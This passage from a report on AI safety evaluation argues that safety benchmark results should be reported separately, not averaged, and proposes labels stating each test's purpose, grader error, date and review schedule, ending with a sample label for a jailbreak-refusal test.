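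The developer should not average these tests into one safety score, because an average can hide a serious weakness. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where several of Ren's co-authors work, publishes a dashboard that separates capability from risk. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, it has separate leaderboards for text, vision and risks. But the risk ranking is itself an average of six tests. A model that scores 90 on five tests and 30 on the sixth has the same average, 80, as a model that scores 80 on all six. If the sixth test covers help with biological weapons, a regulator needs to see that score separately.

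The label should state what a benchmark measures and who or what scores it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* recommends also stating the decision the score is meant to inform and the errors it tends to hide. The label should include a date as well, because benchmarks become outdated. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), a group that studies AI evaluation, warns that fixed lists of benchmarks in government rules are especially vulnerable to this, since officials often cannot update them fast enough. It found that keeping questions private or requiring open-ended answers does not prevent models from saturating a benchmark.

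A complete label for a jailbreak test might read, "This test measures how often a model refuses disguised harmful requests in English chat. It is meant for comparing safety training on one base model. A language model grades the answers and misses about 5 percent of the harmful ones. Across 26 chat models in October 2026, scores had a correlation of 0.10 with capability (95% interval −0.30 to 0.47). The test should be reviewed after each major release and moved to the regression suite once the pass rate stays above 99 percent."
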